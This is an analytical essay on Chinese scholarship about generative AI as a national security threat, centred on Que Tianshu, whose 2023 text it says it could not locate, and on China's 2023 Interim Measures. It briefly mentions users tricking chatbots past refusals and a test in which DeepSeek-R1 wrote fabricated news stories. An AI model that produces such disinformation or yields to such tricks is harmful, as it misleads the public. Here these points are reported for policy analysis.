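# Que Tianshu on the national security risks of generative AI

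## Who is Que Tianshu, and what has Que written about AI and national security?

Que Tianshu (阙天舒) is a Chinese scholar of national security. Que is associated with the argument, from around 2023, that generative AI endangers China's ideological, information and data security. Ideological security is an official term for protecting the ruling party's values and narratives from rival ones. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large amounts of data. Chinese authors often use "ChatGPT-type" to describe any conversational system built on a large language model, including those not made by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. China's rules for generative AI services, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023.

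### Que's post and publications

Eleven searches for Que's name, in Chinese and in English, found nothing by or about Que. The searches did not reach university staff pages, Chinese journal indexes or other scholars' footnotes, where a Chinese academic's work would normally appear, so the lack of results is only weak evidence that the writings don't exist.

Que probably works at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, though no staff page or author's note was available to confirm this. Two articles published before ChatGPT in the journal 国际安全研究 (*International Security Studies*) are also attributed to Que. The first, written with Zhang Jiteng in 2020, is 人工智能时代背景下的国家安全治理:应用范式、风险识别与路径选择 (roughly "National security governance in the age of artificial intelligence: application paradigms, risk identification and choice of paths"). The second, from 2022, is 数字经济时代的全球数据安全治理与中国策略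 ("Global data security governance in the age of the digital economy, and China's strategy"). The exact titles, years and co-author are unconfirmed because no full text, abstract or citation could be found for either article.

The 2023 text is harder to identify because its title, venue and month are unknown. Searching for it by subject would be slow because there are so many papers on AI-generated content. Wuhan University Library (2024) found 335 from 2022 and 3,188 from 2023 in CNKI, the main Chinese index of academic journals, though these cover far more than security studies.

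### The framework of the 2020 article

If the 2020 title is right, it outlines the argument. "Application paradigms" are the ways a state can use AI in its own security work, "risk identification" means sorting the dangers AI brings, and "choice of paths" means deciding how to govern them. The title does not show which uses, risks or paths Que and Zhang had in mind, and it would be a mistake to infer them from what other Chinese authors wrote later.

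Que's 2020 article came out about two years or more before ChatGPT, so Que's interest in AI as a security problem cannot have begun as a reaction to a chatbot. Que was also neither early nor alone in this interest. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, examined official Chinese statements about AI through the idea of securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies special measures. Zeng argues that the central government was already securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, the general public and intellectuals, who include scholars of national security. A Chinese article on AI risk from those years may therefore analyse a danger, contribute to the mobilisation, or quite possibly do both, and readers cannot tell which from the title alone.

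The 2020 title puts uses before dangers, as is common in this literature. Zhang and Xu, in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* (on how AI affects political security and how to govern the risk), start with the technical support that AI can give to political security. They then turn to the risks for China's sovereignty over its own networks, for its ideology and for its political system. They are not trying to keep AI out of government, and one of their remedies is to use it to protect political security more effectively.

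In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Li (2024), writing from a Beijing research institute on international relations, separates the question of why and how AI affects national security from the practical question of how to build the capacity to protect it. Li complains that practice has moved ahead while usable frameworks of analysis remain scarce. This suggests that the 2020 article had not supplied a framework that the field accepted.

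Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Systemic Risk Governance for Artificial Intelligence Development*, object to sorting AI risks by type. They argue that when each type has its own remedy, there is no common measure for weighing one against another, and no proper way to deal with a danger that starts as a matter of public safety and grows into one of national security. They would treat each risk as a node in a connected system and ask what else fails when that node fails. This is a good objection to any plain list, but whether it applies to Que depends on how the 2020 article connects its risks, which the title doesn't show.

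### Holistic national security

Chatbots can be a national security matter in China because its doctrine of holistic national security (总体国家安全观), which Xi Jinping set out in April 2014, covers far more than armies and spies. Xi named eleven fields of security: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. Political security, which in practice means protecting the Communist Party's rule and the socialist system, ranks as the foundation of the others. Later official lists are longer and include data and AI.

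Under the holistic idea of security, an official need only show that a chatbot might shift what citizens believe, carry data abroad, or leave Chinese firms reliant on a product that a foreign company can withdraw. Each of these risks falls within a field that the doctrine already covers. Under a narrower idea of security, the official would have to show that the chatbot helps a foreign army or spy.

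Huang and Yao, two scholars at Huaqiao University, give the most explicit version of this reasoning in *A Reshaped World?*. They divide power among states into technical power, institutional power (over international rules and standards) and discursive power, the least visible of the three, which is the ability to set the terms in which people talk and think. They argue that earlier technologies affected discursive power by carrying messages people had written, while ChatGPT produces the discourse itself, in conversation with the user, so whoever sets its algorithm and content preferences holds the power. They conclude that the resulting "ideological penetration" is harder to notice than in earlier contests between states. Their argument is coherent, but they infer a security risk from what a developer could do without measuring how much conversation with a chatbot changes people's political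 views, and the size of the risk depends on that.

If the doctrine makes nearly every field of public life a field of security, then calling something a security matter no longer indicates how serious it is. Other Chinese scholars apply the doctrine to quite different subjects. Cai, Hu and Liu (2023), in *Risk Response of Artificial Intelligence Production Mode*, apply it to large AI models as a way of organising production. Xu and Zuo (2025), in *China's Approach to Cross-Border Data Flow Governance*, name it as the theoretical foundation of China's rules on moving data abroad. An author's use of the doctrine therefore shows which official vocabulary they are using, but it is weak evidence of how alarmed they are.

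The doctrine also does not require its adherents to favor prohibition. Xu and Zuo describe its accompanying policy goal as coordinating security and development, and a government white paper of 12 May 2025, quoted by Lau (2025), still pairs the two, referring to "consolidating security in development while seeking development in security". On this view, lacking a competitive language model is itself a security problem. A Chinese scholar can therefore call ChatGPT a threat and call for a Chinese equivalent in the same article without contradiction.

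### How a large language model works

A large language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters (175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3), to compute how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Engineers first pre-train the model by having it predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. The pre-trained model writes fluently but is not yet very useful as an assistant, so people write sample conversations for it to imitate, then rank several of its answers to the same question from best to worst. Engineers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and they adjust the first model until its answers score higher. This step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When someone uses the finished product, their question travels over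 the internet to the operator's servers, where the model computes a reply one word at a time. The operator can keep a copy of what the user typed.

Most of the security worries concern a particular part of this process, such as who chooses the training text, who decides which answers rank as good, or who owns the servers. Chinese legal scholars divide the risks in much the same way. *The Operation Mechanism, Legal Risks and Regulatory Methods of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes three stages: preparation, where the concerns are data security and biased algorithms; computation, where private information can leak; and generation, where the disputes are over copyright and trade secrets. In *A study of the governance of generative AI* (2024), submitted in April 2023, Cheng and Jiang sort the risks by training, generated content and use.

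ChatGPT can change its answer within a conversation when a user corrects it, because the correction becomes part of the text it is working from, but its parameters stay the same until the company trains the model again. Huang and Yao write that ChatGPT promptly corrects and records its mistakes when users point them out, and so grows more accurate. This common misunderstanding affects how people see the data risk. A trade secret typed into ChatGPT on Monday does not turn up in a stranger's answer on Tuesday. The risk is that the company keeps a copy on its servers and may later use it as training data.

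### China in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days and more than 100 million in under two months, according to Chen (2023), in *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT"). OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, though users there found ways around the restriction. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, a newsletter article from late February 2023, cites a Nikkei Asia report that regulators had also told large technology companies, including Tencent and Alibaba, not to give the public access to ChatGPT. When Chinese scholars wrote about ChatGPT as a threat that spring, most people in the country could not readily use it.

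Much of the public discussion was instead about Chinese competitors to ChatGPT. What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China* describes social media users asking why a Chinese company had not built it first. Baidu, which runs the country's dominant search engine, was preparing a rival named Ernie Bot. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in February that Baidu would build the bot into its search engine and open it to the public in March. Li argued that Baidu had been developing its Ernie models since 2019 and that a model made in China would suit the Chinese language and market better than one from overseas. Wu Hequan, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, was more cautious, noting that only a few Chinese companies had the computing power for such a system. Yi Weidong, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought that ChatGPT's Chinese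 was still inadequate because it had too little Chinese training data, and saw an opening for a domestic product.

Officials also sounded keen. At a government press conference on 24 February, Chen Jiachang of the Ministry of Science and Technology praised ChatGPT's "vast possibilities". His list of what the ministry would do about AI began with research and wider use in the economy, followed by a governance system to keep AI secure and controllable. The minister, Wang Zhigang, added that China had taken ethical measures for every new technology, including AI.

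Some of the alarm about ChatGPT rested on poor evidence. Pekingnology translates part of a forthcoming journal article by Zhou Ting and Pu Cheng of the Communication University of China, who warned that ChatGPT could become a weapon in "cognitive warfare", the contest to shape what a foreign public believes. As evidence of bias, they cited an exchange, widely shared on Chinese social media, in which ChatGPT supposedly approved of the United States shooting down a stray Chinese civilian balloon but not of China shooting down an American one. When the newsletter's author put the questions to ChatGPT, its answers advised against shooting down either balloon. Answers vary between attempts, so the original exchange may have been genuine, but a single screenshot is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. Zhou and Pu also argued that English-language text from Europe and America dominates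 the training data, which is a much stronger reason to suspect bias.

In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) finds that China's first response reflected a fear of losing ground to the United States in technology and a fear for the country's ideology and the security of its regime. The government addressed both by regulating generative AI at home while pushing to build its own. Huang and Yao observed that scholars had concentrated on what ChatGPT meant for academic ethics and society, and had paid less attention to national security. On 16 November 2023, China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, published an article on how to resolve the security challenges of AI. According to Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the ministry listed risks ranging from data theft to military security, then proposed remedies,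 beginning with better laws.

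## How could ChatGPT-type models threaten China's security, on Que's account?

Que's 2023 text has not been found, so Que's arguments about ChatGPT remain unknown. According to second-hand descriptions, Que worried about ideological, information and data security. These descriptions don't mention two other worries that Chinese scholars often raised that year: misuse of the technology by criminals or hostile states, and technological dependence on foreign models, chips or software that a foreign company or government could withdraw. The reasoning behind all five worries is available only from Que's contemporaries, and Que may have reasoned differently.

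Zou and Liu (2023) cover the whole list in *Research on ChatGPT-like Artificial General Intelligence Governance*. They argue that Western values and the interests of capital are embedded in ChatGPT's algorithms, that the model fabricates public opinion and feeds rumours, that it collects and stores users' data, and that it could hold other countries' economic development hostage. Huang and Yao raise most of the same risks and add battlefield uses and mass unemployment.

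The Ministry of State Security's warning of November 2023 had a different emphasis. It said that AI "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future", Vanessa Cai reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Cai's report mentions data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation and effects on the economy and the military, and Akin Gump's summary is similar. Neither mentions ideology, although Akin Gump's list ends with unspecified "other risks".

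### Ideological and information security

The ideological worry combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence: the training text carries political values, the model's answers convey them, and people who read the answers change their minds.

Few people would dispute the claim about training text. Huang and Yao write that data from the international internet is full of stereotypes and prejudice, and that developers lack the algorithms and money to remove them completely. They add that a state with enough control over the world's network data could deliberately plant material in it. Tian (2025), in *The New Situation of Network Public Discourse Space Governance*, attributes these models' ideological character partly to the choice of data and partly to the design of the algorithm.

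Developers can train a model away from the views in its data, so it matters whether the data or the developers' choices count for more. For comparison, Lithuania's State Security Department reports in *The use of Chinese artificial intelligence chatbots presents challenges* that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen both give users information that fits the Chinese government's ideology. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, finds that Chinese models follow the Communist Party's ideology more closely with each new release. Such a steady trend probably comes from developers' decisions, since the available text doesn't change so regularly. This supports Huang and Yao's view that whoever sets a model's preferences holds the power. It also weakens the argument that a model trained mostly on English text must end up with Western politics.

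Two Chinese researchers, Zeng Qinghuai and Mao Weizhun, tested whether ChatGPT's answers convey political values. Jia and Wang (2025) describe the experiment in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (on how generative AI affects international security). Zeng and Mao collected 173 US foreign-policy actions between 1950 and 2024, of five kinds: sanctions and embargoes, vetoes in the UN Security Council, military interventions, covert action and the overthrow of governments, and combat operations abroad. They gave ChatGPT a factual outline of each event and asked it to summarise the event and explain the motives. They then compared the emotional tone of ChatGPT's text with that of the outline, using scores for each. ChatGPT made American actions look more legitimate and demonised America's opponents.

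This is evidence of slant, but there is another possible explanation. Anyone who asks why a government did something will tend to get that government's own reasons, and governments give flattering reasons. To show that ChatGPT favours the United States in particular, the researchers would need to ask it the same questions about Chinese or Russian actions. Running the test on a Chinese model, and in both Chinese and English, would help separate the developer's influence from the effect of the language. Jia and Wang mention no such comparisons and don't say how large the difference in tone was.

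They also conclude from the experiment that ChatGPT leads its users towards a favourable view of American policy. But the experiment, as they describe it, compared texts and did not measure whether readers' views changed. The claim that users change their minds is the weakest step in the ideological argument. In *Guided Intelligence*, a report that discusses the Chinese models popular in 2025, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency says that researchers have only just begun to study how far chatbots can influence people's views and decisions, such as how they vote.

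Jia and Wang give some evidence that Chinese readers are not easily persuaded. They say that Western "historical nihilism", the official Chinese label for accounts of the past that undermine the Party's own, has had less and less effect on China over the past decade. They blame this on human propagandists producing too little material, with too little variety, and say that AI will solve this problem. It is at least as likely that Chinese readers distrust the source, in which case more material won't help much. Still, a chatbot differs from a propaganda broadcast because the user has chosen to ask it a question. Huang and Yao think an operator could also learn a group's habits from its conversations and tailor the message to that group, which older propaganda could do only crudely.

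The worry about information security is partly about whom people believe. Huang and Yao argue that when anyone can make a convincing video, the state and the mainstream media lose control of the production of credible news. They say people also begin to dismiss genuine footage as fake, and the government's own statements lose authority. This last step is doubtful, because people who stop trusting what they see online might rely on official sources more, and Huang and Yao offer no evidence either way. Their main example is a series of fake videos of an American president's speeches, which made people worry about the president's health. It shows that fakes circulate and can cause alarm, but not that they cause a general loss of trust in government.

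### Data and the pasted document

Chinese writers on data security worried especially about officials using ChatGPT. Zhou Zhibo (2023), in *ChatGPT 模型引入我国数字政府建设* (on bringing ChatGPT into China's digital government), expects ChatGPT to make public services friendlier and more efficient, but warns that its use could endanger the state's sovereignty over its data and citizens' rights over theirs. According to Huang and Yao, the state's sovereignty is at risk because a government must give a model relevant documents to get useful advice, and it can't rule out that the model's operator will keep them.

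Suppose that in 2023 an employee of a Chinese port company pastes an internal shipping schedule into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the employee has to reach it indirectly. CUHK Business School's *When data security drives AI preference* lists the usual routes as Microsoft's Azure cloud service, virtual private networks (VPNs) and third-party proxies.

The choice of route affects who can read the schedule. A VPN carries the employee's encrypted connection to OpenAI, so the VPN company can normally see that someone is using ChatGPT but not the text. If a third-party proxy passes questions on through its own account, its operator can read the text and keep a copy. With Azure, the schedule goes to Microsoft's servers under a business contract. The unofficial routes therefore add risks, and a small proxy business may well protect the schedule less carefully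 than OpenAI would.

If OpenAI keeps a copy of the schedule, its investigators or a hacker could read it, and an American court or agency could demand it with a valid legal order. These are all more reliable ways to obtain the schedule than waiting for a later model trained on the conversation to repeat it.

The weakest step in the argument is from a stored copy to harm for China. Someone has to know the schedule is there, or search for it among an enormous number of other conversations, and then find a use for it. This is unlikely for one schedule, but more plausible if thousands of employees at ports, ministries and arms makers do the same thing for years, or if an intelligence agency is already interested in a particular person.

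OpenAI has provided good evidence that operators read what users type. Its *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* announced that the company had banned a ChatGPT account linked to one individual, and described in some detail a system of "cyber special operations" inside China. OpenAI probably learned at least part of this from what the account's user had typed. If so, someone with knowledge of a sensitive Chinese programme gave information about it to an American company, which read it and made it public. This is very close to what Chinese scholars had warned about.

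Huang and Yao also use a port example, but to illustrate a different danger. They imagine one government using AI to gather and connect information about another country's port traffic and movements of key resources, which would give it early warning of preparations for war. Because the AI can draw on material that is already online, keeping Chinese workers off ChatGPT would protect the internal schedule but would not prevent this kind of analysis.

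A company can now run a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's on its own machines, so the schedule in the example need not leave the company. If the employee uses DeepSeek's own chatbot instead, DeepSeek receives the text. No foreign operator is involved, but the text could still leak. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, create a further problem because they may open files that nobody decided to share. Ji reports in *China vows stricter AI safeguards as OpenClaw sparks security fears* that Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, called security and compliance core challenges as Chinese users and businesses were rapidly adopting one such agent, OpenClaw.

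### Misuse by criminals and states

Generative AI makes propaganda and fraud easier to produce. Jia and Wang estimate that a professional needs several hours to several days to make an article or video that will influence an audience, while an ordinary user with a chatbot can produce something on a chosen theme in minutes. In February 2025 they tested this by asking DeepSeek-R1 for news items about the discovery of alien life. It wrote ten, each of 100 to 200 Chinese characters, with invented data, institutions and interviews. One described a space probe picking up a signal that contained prime numbers. The model labelled the stories as fictional after the researchers promised in the prompt not to publish them, but a less scrupulous user could delete the labels.

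The experiment shows how easily a model can produce false stories, but not whether anyone would believe them. Jia and Wang address this with an analogy from evolution. They argue that a campaign that releases thousands of different rumours does not need to know in advance which will work. Most will die out, but the few that suit readers of a particular nationality, class or level of education will keep spreading. They give the example of a 2023 claim by the US Navy secretary, Carlos Del Toro, that China built warships with slave labour. They call it false and say it had almost no effect on audiences in China or in third countries. With AI, they argue, the United States could make thousands of such claims, and readers' responses would determine which ones spread.

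This argument is clever, but it works only if the rumours reach readers. A rumour meant for people in China has to stay up on platforms that Chinese censors police, and posting thousands of versions gives the censors thousands of chances to notice the campaign. The argument is more convincing for audiences abroad, where China has no such control.

Jia and Wang describe another threat, which doesn't depend on persuading the public. Networks of fake accounts could imitate popular anger well enough to mislead officials, who would then make policy for a public mood that doesn't exist. Older fake accounts repeated themselves and were fairly easy to spot, but a language model can give each account its own writing style. This may be the more serious danger in a country without competitive national elections, where officials rely heavily on online comment to judge what people think.

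The "cyber special operations" in OpenAI's announcement show that China is a source of the threat as well as a target. OpenAI says they combine online manipulation with offline coercion, and that their targets include dissidents at home and critics and senior officials abroad. It warns against measuring such operations by likes and retweets, which is fair because threats can silence a critic even if the campaign's posts persuade nobody. The case supports the general claim that states will exploit chatbots for political ends, but it is hard to reconcile with Jia and Wang's view that Western warnings about Chinese cognitive warfare are a false counter-accusation.

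Huang and Yao cited a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that ChatGPT could help people without technical knowledge produce malicious code. They also expected more convincing telephone and online fraud, and noted that users could already trick chatbots into answering requests the chatbots were supposed to refuse. The warning about code has held up well. *Red Lines* finds that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Anyone, including criminals inside China, can download many of these models, so blocking ChatGPT offers little protection.

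### Technological dependence

Huang and Yao expected the leading country in algorithms or computing power to gain an advantage that others could not overcome. Training large models takes years of investment, and they thought countries under chip restrictions would find it especially hard to catch up. A country that fell behind could learn from the leaders, which would deepen its reliance on them, or it could continue to take in industries that richer countries no longer wanted. Zou and Liu doubted that the second option would last, because companies have less reason to move production to low-wage countries if AI does the work more cheaply than people.

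Dependence on a supplier becomes a security problem when the supplier can cut off access, and the Chinese worry about this proved justified. CUHK Business School reports that OpenAI decided to withdraw completely from China in 2024, ending the access Chinese companies had through Azure and other workarounds. Anthropic, another American developer, had never made its Claude models available there. A Chinese business that had built a product on OpenAI's models would have had to find a replacement.

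Huang and Yao's prediction about catching up was much less accurate. DeepSeek released its V3 model openly in 2024 and followed it with R1, which Jia and Wang praise for strong reasoning at a very low training cost. By June 2026, CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and other tasks. Many of these models have open weights, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. A foreign supplier that closes a company's account cannot take back a model the company has already downloaded.

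DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals have greatly reduced China's dependence on American models, but its dependence on advanced chips remains the stronger part of the argument. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* notes that DeepSeek succeeded despite an American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, which convinced some observers that the ban was futile or even counterproductive. But a good model trained under the ban does not show that China no longer needs the chips. The same engineers could presumably have trained a better model with more of them, and serving each additional user takes computing power. A company that wants to expand can reuse a downloaded model, but it has to buy more computing capacity.

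The fear of dependence also conflicted with the fear for ideology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argues that after ChatGPT appeared, China favoured economic stimulus and flexible regulation so that its companies could catch up. It says Chinese leaders regularly use technology for growth when they feel vulnerable and tighten ideological control when they feel strong. If that is right, alarm about foreign chatbots did not lead directly to strict control of Chinese ones, and DeepSeek's success may bring more control than the fear of ChatGPT did.

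### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, a rival sees those steps as a threat and responds, and both may end up less secure. Zeng argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that this happened with generative AI. China's anxious response to ChatGPT, followed by DeepSeek's success, caused similar anxiety in the United States, and the race between the two countries intensified.

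American reactions fit this account well. ChinaFile recalls that the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race. *Red Lines* warns that countries adopting Chinese models will become dependent on them, take in Communist Party ideology and expose themselves to Chinese intelligence, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Huang and Yao make almost the same argument about Washington. Jia and Wang give a reason to expect things to get worse. They think that whoever floods the information space first has a large advantage in cognitive warfare, because first impressions are hard to change, so most states will be tempted to strike first.

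Calling something a security threat, or securitising it, can itself feed the dilemma. The practice is not unique to China: Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) study it in twenty-five statements from the United States in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. The Chinese word for securitisation, 安全化, can also mean building the capacity to protect security in a particular field, which is how Li uses it. A Chinese scholar who calls for the 安全化 of AI may therefore be asking for better defences rather than emergency powers.

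Que could reply to Zeng that a warning can be accurate even if it alarms a rival. OpenAI withdrew from China, and operators can read what their users type. Que could add that China had strong commercial reasons to build its own language models and would have done so without any scholar's warning about ideology. This is compatible with Zeng's argument, because Zeng treats China's fear of losing the technological competition as a separate cause.

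The reply is more convincing about data and dependence than about ideology. A Chinese company that runs a model on its own computers protects its documents without threatening anyone. But China also protects its ideological security by having developers keep their models' answers close to the Party's line. When those models spread abroad, foreign users get the same answers, which Lithuania's security service is warning about.

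## What does Que propose, and how does it compare with China's 2023 rules?

Que's proposals on generative AI are unknown without the 2023 text, so only the title of the 2020 article can be compared with China's rules. A title gives little to compare, so it helps to include a contemporary whose proposals are on record.

Zhou Zhibo, writing about government use of ChatGPT, made four proposals. The first is to sort data by type and sensitivity, presumably to keep the most sensitive documents out of the model. The second is a complete chain of liability, so that someone is responsible for a harmful output. The third is for the state to accept a duty to protect citizens' rights over their data, and the fourth is for it to guide and develop the technology. Sorting data and developing models at home both seem meant to protect the state's sovereignty over its data. The chain of liability seems to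 address another of Zhou's worries, that government would lose its public character if a model took over part of its work. Que may have wanted something quite different.

### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures have 24 articles and apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content, including through a programming interface that other companies build on. They do not cover a university that trains a model for research or a bank that uses one only among its own staff.

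Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false and harmful information. Article 14 requires providers that find illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter to the authorities.

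Other articles apply to earlier stages of a model's development. Article 7 requires developers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, and to take effective measures to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 covers the people who label data by hand, whose judgements help to shape a chatbot's politics. Developers must give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work.

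Article 11 is the main provision on data security. A provider may not collect unnecessary personal information, illegally keep inputs that identify a user, or illegally pass them to others. How strict the limits on keeping and sharing are depends on other laws, which decide what a company may keep and for how long. Article 12 requires labels on generated images, video and similar content, under rules for "deep synthesis" (the official term for deepfakes and related techniques) that took effect in January 2023.

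Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In the filing, a company registers what its algorithm does and submits an assessment of its own risks. A chatbot that answers the public's questions on any subject would almost certainly fall under this rule.

The Measures are much milder on technological dependence. Article 6 encourages domestic innovation in algorithms, chips and software, and the use of "safe and reliable" versions of them, but it doesn't require anyone to buy Chinese products. Article 20 is stricter on foreign services. If a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese law, the CAC is to have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice would mean blocking it.

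Access to ChatGPT was already narrowing under older rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences required for deep synthesis.

### What changed between April and July

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions. The CAC approved the rules at a meeting on 23 May, according to the official Chinese text. The seven bodies issued them on 10 July and published them on 13 July.

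The final text is much less strict than the draft, as a comparison by the law firm Zhong Lun (2023) shows. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could promise. The final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. The regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for violations that no other law covered. The draft required every service offered to the public to apply for a security assessment before launch, but the final text limits this duty to services that can sway public opinion. The exemption for research and internal use was also new, and Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), also of Han Kun, say that it greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models and reassured those that wanted AI for their own office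 work.

The draft banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed. The final text dropped this ban, although the tailored persuasion that Huang and Yao fear depends on such profiling. The final text also dropped the draft's requirement that users give their real identities. This may have done little to reduce the state's ability to identify users, because the draft took the requirement from the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force.

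In revising the draft, the regulators mostly relaxed demands that companies could not meet technically and kept their political ones. They also made some parts stricter. They added national security to the purposes in Article 1, where the draft had mentioned only healthy development and regulated use. They banned content that harms the nation's image, though they dropped a vaguer ban on anything that might disturb economic or social order. They also introduced a duty to report illegal content and an article on foreign services, and added chips to the list of things that should be safe and reliable.

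### Matching the ideas to the articles

In the table, "adopted" means only that the idea appears in the Measures, wherever the drafters got it.

| Idea | Where it comes from | Articles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in the state's own security work | Title of Que's 2020 article | None | Absent |
| Identifying the risks of AI | Title of Que's 2020 article | 4, 17 | Partly covered: the articles name harms but do not rank them |
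| Sorting data by type and sensitivity | Zhou | 6 | Partly covered: only for opening public data |
| A complete chain of liability | Zhou | 9, 14 | Partly covered: nearly all of it falls on the provider |
| A state duty to protect citizens' data rights | Zhou | 11, 19 | Partly covered: mostly a duty of companies |
| State guidance and development of the technology | Zhou | 5, 6 | Adopted, as encouragement without a budget or deadline |

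The table has no row for the third part of Que's title, the choice of paths, because the title doesn't name any. The other two parts are so general that they were almost certain to partly match China's 2023 rules.

A more informative difference is that the Measures contain nothing about the state using AI to protect itself, an idea that appears in Zhang and Xu and in the title of Que's article. The Measures regulate companies that serve the public. A ministry that uses a chatbot internally offers no such service, so the Measures don't cover Zhou's main subject either, and none of the 24 articles specifies which documents civil servants should keep out of a chatbot.

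### Did Que influence the rules?

The month in which Que's 2023 text appeared would settle part of this question, but it is unknown. If the text appeared before 11 April, Que anticipated the rules. If it appeared during the comment period, it could have been a response to the draft, and if it appeared after 13 July, it could only be a commentary on the finished rules. The CAC approved the rules thirteen days after the comment period ended, so an article published in June would have had very little chance of changing them.

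Even an early date would not show influence, because much of the Measures came from rules older than ChatGPT. Article 12 relies on the deep synthesis rules and Article 17 on the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, while the draft's security assessment requirement cited a 2018 regulation. A scholar who recommended such controls in 2023 would have been recommending existing CAC practice. Zhou likewise proposed sorting data, which the Data Security Law had made national policy in 2021.

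Officials gave three reasons for the Measures when answering reporters' questions. The first was an instruction from Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to value general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. The second was practical problems such as false information, data security and bias, and the third was the need to carry out existing laws. The officials did not credit any scholar, though they seldom would in such documents.

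Companies and legal experts outside government tried to shape the text. Sun and Zeng note in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that their public statements about the draft hint at what they submitted. A submission by Que, an advisory post at the CAC or a citation in an official document would be real evidence that Que had influence.

### Sending a document abroad

The Measures have no article on moving data out of China. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the CAC's detailed rules under them cover it instead. These laws matter far more than the Measures for the port employee who pastes a shipping schedule into ChatGPT, and whether the transfer is legal depends on what the schedule contains.

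If the data contains a state secret, such as the movements of naval vessels, sending it by any route is illegal under the secrecy law. If it counts as "important data", the company needs the CAC to approve a security assessment before the data leaves. Important data is vaguely defined as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the requirement, so that a company need not apply for an assessment of data as important unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

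If the data included crew members' names, the law on personal information would apply. Since March 2024, most companies can send abroad the ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment or a special contract. This exemption does not cover operators of critical infrastructure, and a large port may well be one. The employee can probably send a timetable of commercial ships abroad lawfully if it contains no names and nothing on an official list, but might still be breaking the company's own rules.

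These laws work best when a company plans a data transfer and consults its lawyers first. An employee in a hurry does neither, and the company may never learn of the transfer. The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval, but this offers little protection once OpenAI holds a copy in the United States.

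Data can also leak without a spy or a court order. *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* (2025), a study of the Measures, describes a fault at OpenAI in March 2023 that let some users see parts of other people's chats and payment details.

The government does not think it has solved the problem. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some people in China still put sensitive information into foreign AI products, and that this was leaking data abroad on a large scale. He has better access to evidence than outside scholars, but his ministry has an interest in the public taking the threat seriously.

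### Criticism of the Measures

Critics object most to how much the Measures require of providers. Article 9 gives a provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content, even though it cannot know in advance what its model will write. *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* reports that people who commented on the draft thought this inappropriate and bad for the development of AI. Unlike a newspaper editor, who can read an article before publication, the provider of a chatbot with millions of users can only filter, test and retrain, and the phrase "effective measures" does not specify how much of this is enough.

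*Chinese Assessments of AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls the industry's obligations cumbersome and says that regulators are turning them into detailed technical standards, partly to stop chatbots giving politically undesirable answers. Detailed standards make the obligations less vague but compliance more expensive, which Baidu can afford more easily than a start-up can.

Chinese legal scholars object instead to how the Measures govern data and content. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* (on the legal risks of generative AI and how to govern them), an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, argues that a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its training data. It therefore proposes letting developers make wider use of copyrighted and personal material that is already public. For content, it recommends borrowing from "constitutional AI", a method in which developers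 write down principles and have a model use them to criticise and revise its own answers, with continuing feedback and evaluation.

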